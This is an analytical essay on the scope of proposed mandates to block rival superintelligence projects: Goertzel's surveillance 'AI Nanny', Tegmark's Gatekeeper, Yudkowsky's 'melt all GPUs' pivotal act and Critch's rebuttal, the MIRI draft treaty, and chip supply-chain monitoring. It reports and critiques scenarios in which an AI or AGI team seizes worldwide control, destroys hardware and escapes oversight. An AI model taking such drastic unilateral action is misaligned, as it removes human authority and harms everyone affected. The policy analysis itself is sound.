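# How far a mandate to block rival superintelligence projects must extend

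## What it means to block every rival project

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some researchers fear that such a system could escape human control and drive humanity extinct, and that companies and states racing one another will build it before anyone knows how to make it safe. In response, several writers have proposed that one AI system, or one coalition of states, should stop everyone else from building superintelligence. A *blocking mandate* is the authority and duty to do this, and the *enforcer* is whoever holds it.

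In late 2026 no state, coalition or AI system holds a mandate to block every rival superintelligence project. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons (Los Angeles Times, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). In September 2026 they agreed to create an alert system for serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In an interview after another summit in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement, but he also insisted that American laboratories keep their technological lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

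### Why the task has no obvious boundary

The instruction "prevent any other superintelligence" is broader than it sounds, because enforcing it means acting on whatever could lead to one. An enforcer that waited until a rival superintelligence existed might face an opponent able to outwit it, so it must step in earlier. The earlier stages of a superintelligence project look much like ordinary work in computing, such as a company fitting out a data center or a graduate student publishing a faster way to train a model.

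It is uncertain how long before superintelligence a project would have to be stopped. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a model treaty on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours a halt. They concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. They also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that performs at human level across all cognitive tasks, to arrive before superintelligence, and they worry that an AGI able to automate AI research could close the remaining distance in months or a few years. They therefore designed the treaty to halt progress before anyone builds such an AGI.

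The prohibition already extends beyond superintelligence to some human-level systems. To enforce it against those systems, a coalition has to restrict the training that might produce them, which extends the prohibition further. Each extension adds safety margin but also covers more projects that would never have led to a superintelligence, and the original instruction sets no limit on how far to go.

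### The forms proposed

In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes an "AI Nanny", a system with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers. Its purpose is to prevent the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, either forever or until humanity understands how to bring it about well. His earlier essay *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) specifies the system more fully. It connects the system to worldwide surveillance, gives it a massive contingent of robots, and requires it to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he admits is somewhat arbitrary. The essay's blocking clause covers technologies "that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals" and does not mention superintelligence. Those goals include abolishing disease and scarcity, and the system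 relies on surveillance to watch for threats to them, so the clause, read literally, would forbid a cheap way of hiding from sensors. Goertzel also gives the system a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance. This might protect a popular technology, but it offers little to an obscure one.

According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of "Friendly AI", an AI whose goals reliably remain good for humans. Goertzel answers that the hardest of those problems is keeping a system's goals stable while it radically improves itself, and his Nanny is instructed not to radically improve itself.

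In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark described a more restrained machine called the "Gatekeeper". *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises it as a superintelligence that is meant to stop anyone from building a second one and to interfere no more than this requires. Helper robots of slightly subhuman intelligence abound in this scenario and human-machine cyborgs exist, but technological progress is "forever stymied". The goal of minimal interference is therefore compatible with a permanent end to progress, and it allows a great deal of interference if that much is necessary.

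Two other futures among the twelve that Tegmark presents as possible need no superintelligent enforcer. In "1984", a human-led surveillance state permanently curtails progress toward superintelligence and bans certain kinds of AI research. In "Reversion", society returns to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish. This removes the need to decide which research is dangerous, but society gives up nearly all modern technology. Both futures are useful here as examples of the broadest mandates.

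A *pivotal act* is an action with a large and lasting good effect on humanity's prospects, such as ending the danger that someone builds a hostile superintelligence. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. People discussing it often assume that the operators of an early AGI would use the AGI for one decisive task, and the usual example is destroying every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. Although such an act is a single event rather than a standing duty, the requirement that its effect last makes it similar to a mandate. An enforcer that destroyed the existing chips and then withdrew would only cause a delay, because factories can make more. The act must therefore either disable the factories for good or leave something behind that keeps watch.

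Under a treaty coalition, governments would block rival projects. In the MIRI draft agreement, the United States and China lead a group of states that caps the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and restricts some research. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt "must extend to all countries". They estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that a joint pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. Each signatory must refrain from building superintelligence and stop anyone within its jurisdiction from doing so, but toward outsiders, according to MIRI's *Summary*, it need only "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures". The draft permits but does not require sanctions against a state or group that tries to build superintelligence and,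 in the extreme case, targeted cyber or military operations. The agreement therefore amounts to a full blocking mandate only if some member can be relied on to use these powers.

An agreement that only slows AI development does not meet the definition. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes limits on new training runs ranging from a mild restriction that slows development to an intense one that stops it. A slowdown might reduce risk, but it leaves every participant free to reach superintelligence later.

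### What an AI project needs

An enforcer cannot seize a superintelligence that does not yet exist, so it has to restrict the inputs needed to build one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) names compute, data and algorithms as the primary drivers of AI progress. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run an AI, and at the frontier it comes from thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Data is the text, code, images and other material a model learns from. Algorithms are the methods it uses to learn, and *algorithmic progress* is any improvement in them that reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Skilled people are also an input, because they find the methods and make them work, and at present few people can advance the frontier.

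*Training* sets a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Large models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. An automated process, not an engineer, adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's performance. *Inference* is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Training a frontier model takes a large cluster of chips weeks or months, and the resulting weights are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy.

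The same chips can do both training and inference. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing AIs but stop the training of much stronger ones, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips in a given building are doing. Inference can also be dangerous, since a finished model that is good enough at research can help design its successor.

A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Analysts measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second. To compare different hardware, they convert its speed into *H100-equivalents*, multiples of the speed of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the numerical precision common in training. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

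*Breakout time* is the time a project needs to reach superintelligence once it starts to break the rules. In that time, an enforcer has to notice the violation, convince itself that the evidence is good, and stop the project. Slow inspections and diplomatic argument are workable if the rules keep violators two years from superintelligence, but not if they keep them only two weeks away. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a verified pause between the United States and China, finds that an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a secret breakout would have to open a lead of some minimum length over the other country before it became decisive.

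### Substitution between inputs

If an enforcer fully controls one input, the mandate may stop at that input unless a project can still reach superintelligence by using more of another. If a project can do so, the enforcer must either control the other input as well or accept that the block will eventually fail.

A small calculation shows how a better algorithm makes up for fewer chips. The duration of a training run is roughly

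T = F / (N × s × u)

where F is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, s the speed of each chip and u the share of that speed the run achieves in practice. Take a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the size above which the MIRI draft would prohibit training, on 1,000 H100s working at half their peak speed. It takes about 23 days. Now suppose that somebody finds a method that reaches the same capability with a third of the operations. About 333 chips will finish the job in the same 23 days, and an inspector who looks only for clusters of 1,000 will miss them.

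Patience is a substitute too. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft would allow outside monitored facilities, would need almost four years for the original run and about sixteen months with the better method. (The figures are illustrative, and they ignore memory limits and the other difficulties of training a large model on a small machine.)

Scher and colleagues accept the general point. They pair their limits on training with limits on research because AIs could keep getting more capable through better algorithms and software. On this view, an enforcer that starts by monitoring chips eventually has to supervise scientists too.

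The inputs also depend on one another, which helps the enforcer. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a project short of chips will be slower to find better algorithms as well as to run them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists this need for compute among the factors that determine whether governments can verify a research ban. But the same paper forecasts that AI will automate much of AI research, and a project with many chips but few experts could then run AI models in place of the researchers it lacks.

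The argument over how far a mandate must extend is largely about how many chips a given improvement in methods can replace. If a modest improvement could offset the loss of nine chips in ten, controlling chips alone would achieve little. But controlling chips might be nearly sufficient if finding that improvement without large clusters would take decades, at least for those decades.

### Activities, actors and time

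Proposals that share the aim of blocking superintelligence can differ enormously in reach, and it helps to separate three dimensions.

One way mandates differ is in the range of activities that the enforcer forbids or supervises. A narrow mandate might cover only very large training runs. A broader one might also cover chip manufacture and *restricted research*, meaning research that a mandate would ban or place under supervision. Goertzel's Nanny also covers fields outside AI, because synthetic biology or nanotechnology could threaten its goals too.

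A mandate's reach also depends on the smallest actor it covers. It can bind only a handful of governments and companies, or it can extend to a university department or a person with a computer at home. The MIRI draft sets its threshold for unmonitored clusters at 16 H100-equivalents, which is meant to exclude most household use. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. It cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, by MIRI's ratio, equals 48 to 160 ordinary PCs. Goertzel argues that as technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less money and less intelligence, which would push any such threshold down. He answers the objection that his Nanny might overlook a rival smarter than itself by comparing the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps, but the comparison holds only if the supervisor can see the entire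 room.

The remaining dimension is time. The pause in *Agreements Have a Clock* runs from 2035 to 2040. Scher and colleagues speak of a halt lasting potentially decades, until developers can build superintelligence safely. Goertzel speaks of 200 years with the option of a second term, and Tegmark's Gatekeeper never stands down. A longer term makes the other two dimensions harder to keep fixed. If methods keep improving, hardware that was harmless in the first year may suffice for a dangerous project in the twentieth, and the enforcer must then cover smaller actors or suppress the improvements. A coalition may also still constrain a state that leaves it. A state could withdraw from the MIRI draft agreement on twelve months' notice, but during those months the remaining members could act to ensure that it kept no capacity to pursue superintelligence.

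## Destroying all GPUs as a worked example

Destroying every GPU became the usual example of a pivotal act because Yudkowsky used it in a written debate in September 2021. He and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, were discussing how hard it would be to build an advanced AI that humans could control, and Ngo was the more hopeful of the two. Yudkowsky expected that once AGI was possible, there would be at best three months to two years in which only a few groups had it. After that, too many groups would have code capable of destroying the world. The first groups would have to use their AGI to stop everyone else in time, and he gave melting every GPU on Earth as an example of an act powerful enough to do so.

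He added at once that he did not plan to do this. He thought any act strong enough to stop every other group would fall outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people in politics will seriously consider, so he picked an example he could disown when people objected. The example is also technically unrealistic. It involves self-replicating microscopic machines that search the entire planet for GPUs, and making sure that an AI could run them without harming anything else would be far harder than the easiest pivotal act he could think of. He did not disclose that act, except to say that it was also outside the Overton window.

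In 2022 Yudkowsky repeated the example, now as "burn all GPUs", in a list of reasons to expect AGI to be lethal. He called it a mild overestimate of the power needed to stop all rivals, and he used it to test ideas for making AI safe. He argued that many of these ideas fail because the system is either too weak to shut down all the world's GPUs, or strong enough to do so but no longer made safe by the idea.

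If we take the example literally, we can also use it to work out how far a blocking mandate must extend, by asking after each round of destruction what a rival could still do.

### Destroying the GPUs, then the factories

If the enforcer destroyed every GPU and then withdrew, a rival could wait for the factories to make new ones. The wait would be roughly

delay = C / (P × a)

where C is the computing capacity the rival needs, P the capacity that the factories produce each year and a the share of that output the rival can get. If a year's output equals half of everything previously installed, replacing the whole stock takes two years. But a project that needs only a twentieth of the old stock, and whose government secures it a fifth of the new chips, is ready in six months. (The figures are illustrative.) The world as a whole would take much longer to recover than the one project the enforcer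 cares about.

In an online discussion of the debate in November 2021, a reader proposed going further and destroying every semiconductor factory on Earth. The reader said that any human of average intelligence could have thought of this, so nobody needed a dangerous AI to come up with a pivotal act. Yudkowsky replied that the act was big but not pivotal. He said that a generation later, people would have rebuilt the factories, or algorithms would have improved so much that the old GPU server farms could run an AGI. The world would then be different, but not obviously better.

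The reader's proposal left installed GPUs in place, so better algorithms alone could defeat it. Destroying both the GPUs and the factories would prevent that. But rivals would still have CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every computer, and would still know how to build factories. They would be free to rebuild, though this might be slow because very few companies can make advanced chips.

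The reader answered that someone who expects AI to kill everyone within six months to two years would still gain a great deal from ten more years. That is five to twenty times as long to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The answer is reasonable if ten years are enough, but nobody knows whether they are, and researchers who test their ideas on AI models would have lost their chips too. Still, the enforcer can stop once the GPUs are destroyed, which isn't true of any stronger version of the example.

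### The "pending an unlock" test

Yudkowsky then said an act would satisfy him if it melted all the GPU farms and also prevented anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. He said this would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock", whereas destroying the factories would only cause a costly delay.

Preventing the construction of new clusters turns a single act of destruction into a blocking mandate with no end date. The enforcer has to look for new clusters wherever people might build them, for as long as people can build them, and be able to destroy each one it finds. An unlock also requires somebody with the authority to lift the ban and a way to decide when, presumably once people know how to build a superintelligence safely. Yudkowsky did not say who that would be. Rivals would have a reason to seize this authority, but if nobody held it, the ban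 would be permanent.

The limit of one GPU is much stricter than the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. A training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which takes 1,000 H100s about 23 days, would take a single H100 about 63 years at the same efficiency. A method that needed a hundredth of the operations would reduce that to under eight months. A rule that counts GPUs would also encourage manufacturers to make bigger ones, so the enforcer would have to limit the speed of each chip. The ban would work only until one permitted chip is enough for a dangerous project, and when that happens depends on how quickly algorithms improve.

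Another reader thought such worries set the standard too high. If the enforcer kept burning GPUs, someone might eventually collect enough CPUs to build an AGI, but this would take a lot of time and money. The reader thought a definition of "pivotal" that demanded safety until the sun became a red giant would be useless. This reader has a point, but an enforcer that settles for "long enough" still has to work out how long a rival would need to build an AGI with CPUs.

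### What counts as a computer

A participant in the same discussion argued that CPUs can do much of the work of GPUs. They recalled a paper from about five years earlier in which a farm of CPUs had competed with the GPUs of the time, though they warned that its authors may all have worked for Intel, which makes CPUs. A half-remembered result on old hardware is weak evidence of how many CPUs it would take to replace a modern GPU cluster. But the ban is supposed to last indefinitely, and over decades even slow, expensive hardware could be enough for a rival.

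The same participant expected chip designers to study how the enforcer tells permitted CPUs from forbidden GPUs. They might then design an AI chip that the enforcer mistakes for a CPU. To prevent this, the enforcer might have to destroy many more kinds of chip from the start. CPUs and GPUs differ in degree, since both do arithmetic and a GPU does more of it in parallel.

An enforcer could avoid the problem by banning any computer above a certain speed, whatever its chip type. A sceptical reader asked whether the plan was to destroy everything faster than 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, which is about the speed of one H100. The reader also asked how the enforcer's machines would recognise a computer, and what they would do about projects like SETI@home, which combined the spare capacity of many volunteers' computers. The rule would need an exception for humans, because on some estimates the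 brain is about that fast. The reader doubted that giving an AI such instructions would be much easier than solving the alignment problem.

A ban on GPUs misses other chips that do the same job. A limit on processing speed covers those chips but misses a thousand slow machines working together, unless the enforcer also monitors the connections between them. The enforcer could instead ban a use, such as training a large model, but would then have to know what software the machines are running. Each change puts more people who have nothing to do with AI under the enforcer's supervision.

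One participant replied to the objections about CPUs and redesigned chips that the enforcer might need to take further steps, but that anyone able to destroy every GPU could take those too. Yudkowsky similarly argued that machines that could safely find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things without much more difficulty. This is a good answer to the objection that the ban would fail, but it makes the mandate's reach more worrying. An enforcer that can easily extend its ban has no practical reason to stop, so any limit has to come from its goals or from whoever directs it.

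### More delay for more damage

The participant who raised the problem of CPUs also suggested thinking of the choice as a curve. It runs from destroying no computers, which causes no delay, to destroying all of them, which suspends AGI development indefinitely, as in the "Butlerian jihad" of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. In between, each additional computer destroyed slows development a little more, but it also adds to the economic disruption because people were using those machines to manage supply chains, do useful work and play video games.

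Nobody in the discussion estimated how much delay a given amount of destruction would cause, but delay is unlikely to rise in proportion to destruction. If a dangerous project needs only a tenth of the world's chips and can get hold of those that remain, destroying the other nine tenths may achieve little, while the economic damage would begin with the first data center. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, makes a similar argument about research. Shutting down 5% of AI research, he writes, would not save 5% of the people whom a superintelligence would otherwise kill. Everyone would die slightly later, and the extra time would be less than 5%, since research does not speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it.

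The enforcer would do best if dangerous projects depended on a kind of chip that hardly anyone else needed. It could then delay those projects for a long time with little disruption to other computer users, which is the main argument for limiting the mandate to specialised AI chips. This trade-off gets worse as AI methods improve, because the enforcer has to destroy or control more computers every year to keep the same margin of safety.

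### Critch's case against pivotal-act intentions

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, argues against AGI developers planning any such act. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously held that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to destroy its competitors' hardware. He agrees with them that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he does not think it follows that the first group must shut down the rest by itself. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI, and that it can show these to influential outsiders who had not thought them possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

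Critch also argues that intending to shut down every other project by force does harm long before a team can act on it. The team will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions, and as it grows its members will start to distrust one another. Once it has a powerful technology, it will be tempted to act rashly before competitors can defend themselves. Those competitors may hear of the plan from former employees, fear for their property and physical safety, and race harder. Critch objects to AGI developers planning to disable AI hardware, but he thinks humanity should develop ways to do so in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet or a nation was developing one unsafely.

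John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered with the example of gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He said the world had not banned it, despite many regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations. He thought a ban on AI would be harder still, because people already understand why plagues are dangerous and no giant economic incentive drives gain-of-function research. Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting every major government to act together. Critch replied that any estimate of the act's chances has to count the fear and panic that the project would cause along the way. Wentworth answered that, even allowing for those reactions, aiming to act alone made success more likely by several orders of magnitude. That estimate was a judgment,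 and neither he nor Critch offered a calculation.

A year later Wentworth partly retracted his comment. Governments had still not banned research on AI capabilities, and he did not expect them to, but they had moved slightly closer to stopping it than he had foreseen. The alert system that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 is another small step, but far short of a ban.

Yudkowsky replied to Critch more bluntly, calling the idea of humanity developing an emergency capability of this kind "obviously impossible in real life" and telling him to try getting gain-of-function research banned first. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* similarly objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan for people who have no way to make the United Nations care. The blogger Scott Alexander took a middle position. He agreed that founding a company to commit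 a pivotal act might be a bad idea, but thought that good people who happened to become able to commit one should perhaps do so, because having that ability would be evidence that other groups were close behind and that regulation had not been enough.

Another commenter on the Forum described a trade-off between technical ability and political power. Someone with unlimited amounts of either would not need the other, but any realistic plan needs some of both. Critch welcomed this description. For an enforcer, political support can replace much of the searching and force, because owners who accept its authority will report their chips. Without that support, the enforcer has to find every chip itself and expect resistance at each one.

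### The people and governments that remain

Destroying every GPU would still leave the engineers who designed the chips, the companies that bought them and the governments that wanted the resulting AI. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argued that after an AGI team melted the GPUs, every government would treat the team as an enemy, and countries would rebuild the factories in a more hostile world. To prevent this, the team would need an AI that could defeat every military, and would have to take over the world's governments or win them to its side. The commenter concluded that any real pivotal act would turn the team into an AI-powered world government. Someone replied that propaganda might work without military force, but the commenter counted that as another way of becoming the world's government.

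Yudkowsky had conceded much of this in 2021, when a reader predicted that the nearest authority would arrest the team and confiscate its AGI. He could not see how anyone would get into a position to carry out the act in a world like the present one, even if the alignment problem were solved. He did not expect the owners of the big AI laboratories, or their local governments, to go along with it knowingly. The nearest thing he could imagine was an emergency pact between Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the government of Singapore. The reader doubted this would be enough, because larger governments would be tempted to seize the AGI and the team.

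Critch's sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), proposes that many people and institutions bring about the change of course through many separate acts. Coordinating them takes more effort, but he thinks this approach may be more practical and involve less extreme risks than a single act. According to one commenter's paraphrase, Yudkowsky objected that Critch's example still contained steps outside the Overton window. If so, somebody would still have to take drastic steps, though dividing the work among many institutions may make those steps more legitimate.

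Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* nevertheless gives a reason for focusing on hardware. If Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, his superiors would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it no longer needed. If one researcher dropped out, someone else would make a comparable discovery a few months later. Chips are scarcer than people willing to use them. But destroying the chips once would not be enough, because someone would always be ready to use the next batch.

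Yudkowsky's actual proposal is a treaty under which governments would gather the specialised chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centers and permit their use only under international supervision. The ban would have to hold everywhere, because even if data centers were legal only in Iceland, they could still produce a superintelligence that kills everyone. If a state built an unmonitored data center and diplomacy failed, the signatories would destroy it with conventional weapons. This is closer to Critch's position than their 2022 exchange suggests, since both would now have public authorities destroy hardware, and only in emergencies. The treaty would keep the chips in guarded buildings, and the signatories could release them if they lifted the ban. Factories would continue to produce new chips, so the supervisors would need to know about every AI chip from the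 day it was made.

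## Controlling chip factories and their suppliers

Supervisors can register every new AI chip only if chips come from a small number of places. Scher and colleagues, writing in 2025, describe the supply chain as narrow, specialised, relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret, and their treaty relies on this to keep new chips from disappearing. Events since then mostly support this description for the most advanced chips, but China has shown that a state can make usable AI chips without the best chipmaking machines.

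### From design to server

An AI chip begins as a design, a set of files that specifies billions of transistors and how they connect. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, but controlling design gives an enforcer little leverage because a rival can hire engineers and design its own chips. Huawei and Cambricon have done so in China, and by June 2026 they were set to dominate the country's market for AI servers, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026).

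A factory, or *fab*, builds the design onto a silicon wafer one layer at a time. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light. Light with a shorter wavelength can produce finer patterns, so the most advanced fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is still the only maker of EUV machines, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). It sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Taiwan, South Korea, China and the United States together accounted for 99% of its total equipment sales that quarter, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). With so few machines and buyers, an enforcer could track each new EUV machine. The German company Zeiss is ASML's only supplier for some of its mirrors,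 according to Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

Chip factories are also concentrated. In 2025 the Taiwanese company TSMC made around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do the computing. Most AI chips were made using versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants could run. This concentration makes inspection easier, but diplomacy is harder because many states do not recognise Taiwan. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty without signing it, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

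An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that quickly supply it with data. Scher and colleagues counted two or three dominant makers. In late 2026 these are SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. No Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

Packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. Hart (2026), in *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges*, calls TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, the sharpest supply bottleneck in AI hardware through 2026, but this is a short article on a small news site and weak evidence for a ranking. Finally, an electronics company mounts the packaged chips in servers with networking, power and cooling equipment. Many companies can do this, so an enforcer that began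 its checks at this stage would have far more places to watch.

### What Article VI would require

Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, a technical body serving all the member states would monitor chip factories and their key inputs, from the fabrication of processors and high-bandwidth memory through testing, packaging and assembly. It would then track each AI chip through every sale and transfer until the chip reached a declared data center. Production of AI chips would have to stop wherever this monitoring was not feasible or not yet in place.

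Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI. A fab could therefore go on making smartphone chips with the same process. They cite as a precedent the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years it let inspectors watch former missile factories and weigh, and in some cases x-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Chips are harder to monitor because their function is difficult to judge from the outside, so inspectors would have to see what the fab was making rather than only count trucks at the gate.

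The treaty would presume approval when members ask to buy AI chips from one another and denial when outsiders ask. Its Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, could limit the number of AI chips made worldwide each year. The limit would let members replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but not stockpile chips or build spare capacity to use after leaving the treaty.

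The rules are stricter for the equipment that makes AI chips than for the chips themselves, because chips typically last only a few years, whereas a factory can keep producing them for much longer. Suppose a state buys 100,000 AI chips that each last five years, then leaves the treaty and can buy no more. Its stock will be gone within five years. If it had instead acquired a factory making 100,000 chips a year, it would have 500,000 working chips after five years and could keep that number for as long as the factory ran. Scher and colleagues are especially worried about a country that joins the treaty, builds up a supply chain and then withdraws.

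The treaty would give sales of chipmaking equipment no presumption of approval, even within one country. The Executive Council would have to approve each transfer unanimously, after weighing the risk that the recipient would divert the equipment or withdraw from the treaty. Read literally, this means that an American toolmaker could not supply an American AI-chip factory without China's consent, and a Chinese toolmaker would need US consent to supply a Chinese one.

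### Tracking AI chips, banning them or closing the fabs

Tracking lets people keep using new AI chips, but it works only if inspectors notice every diversion. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could ban the production of all new AI chips if inspectors could not monitor production or prevent smuggling. There would then be no new AI chips to smuggle, and the existing stock would shrink as chips wore out. But fabs would still make processors for phones and computers, so inspectors would have to check that no AI chips were among them. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. A government that expelled the inspectors could resume making AI chips in its fabs once it had a design and a supply of HBM.

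To remove that capacity, an enforcer would have to stop the production of all advanced chips. Scher and colleagues do not propose this, but their definition of an advanced chip suggests how broad such a ban would be. It covers any chip made with a process at least as advanced as the 28-nanometre node. (A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer.) Chips at 28 nanometres are widely used in consumer electronics and cars, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). The definition also covers the processors in current phones, laptops and servers, which use newer processes. It would probably cover the memory in those devices too, because the Chinese memory maker CXMT already produces phone memory with features about 12 nanometres wide. The ban would therefore end the production of most new computers, although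 only a few of them would be dangerous.

The draft applies the 28-nanometre line only to trade with outsiders. Members could not sell outsiders advanced chips, or the machines for making them, without the technical body's authorisation, even if the chips had nothing to do with AI. Among themselves, members could trade non-AI chips and equipment freely. This freedom depends on telling equipment for AI chips from equipment for other chips, which the Chinese industry has made difficult.

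### China's partial escape from the chokepoints

In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Chinese chipmakers turned to older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) explains that their engineers expose each wafer several times to make advanced chips that these machines could not produce in a single exposure. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

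China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, uses these machines to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950. Industry insiders think only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC needs about twice as many wafers for the same output. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, believes Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have.

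The DUV machines that can make AI chips also make ordinary 28-nanometre chips, and China produces about two thirds of the world's supply of these. An enforcer that classed DUV machines as AI equipment would therefore also regulate the factories that supply carmakers. If it exempted the machines, it would leave open a route to AI chips that SMIC already uses. It could also let the machines stay and inspect what each fab made, but only if the state that owned the fab consented.

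HBM has been a harder obstacle for China. The United States tightened its controls on HBM exports to China in December 2024 and now bars all three leading makers from selling it there. CXMT's version is reportedly in an early trial run. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not disclose who makes it. Chinese companies have obtained advanced HBM through grey-market channels at extra cost, according to a Reuters source cited in CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). Prices of Chinese AI chips rose by 20% to 50% over two months in 2026 as memory became scarcer. The HBM controls have thus raised the price of Chinese AI chips and probably reduced their number, but they have not stopped production.

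How much China's computing capacity matters depends on the purpose of the controls. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an interview from October 2026, co-host Aqib Zakaria estimated that China had around a million H100-equivalents and America more than 30 million. He added that China could reach almost another million remotely, in data centers in Southeast Asia, and warned that all such estimates were uncertain. This is a large lead for a country that wants to stay ahead of China, but a blocking mandate has to prevent dangerous projects altogether. A thousandth of China's capacity would be enough for a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 23 days. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend chips in a single data center, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, though leading Chinese laboratories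 still rely on Nvidia chips for training.

Smugglers have added to the Chinese stock. In October 2026 US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that his paperwork named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where no export licence was needed, and that freight companies then sent the servers on. One order of 27 H100 servers cost about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s if each server held the common eight chips. Some of the chips were older and slower, but 8,500 H100s could complete the same 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run in less than three days.

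The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, so about two years passed between the last of them and the arrest. Investigators may have known earlier, but such a delay would be too long for an enforcer facing a breakout time of a few months. In March 2026, US authorities also charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China, a charge he denies (NDTV Profit, *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). In September, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over exports of a newer Nvidia chip (Tom's Hardware, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

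Article VI should perform better than these export controls. Lui's alleged scheme worked because the manufacturer trusted documents about where the servers were going, whereas treaty inspectors would follow each chip until it was installed. China would also be helping to run the system instead of trying to defeat it. The smuggling record is therefore more useful for predicting how a state outside the treaty would behave, and few such states would have an industry like China's to rely on.

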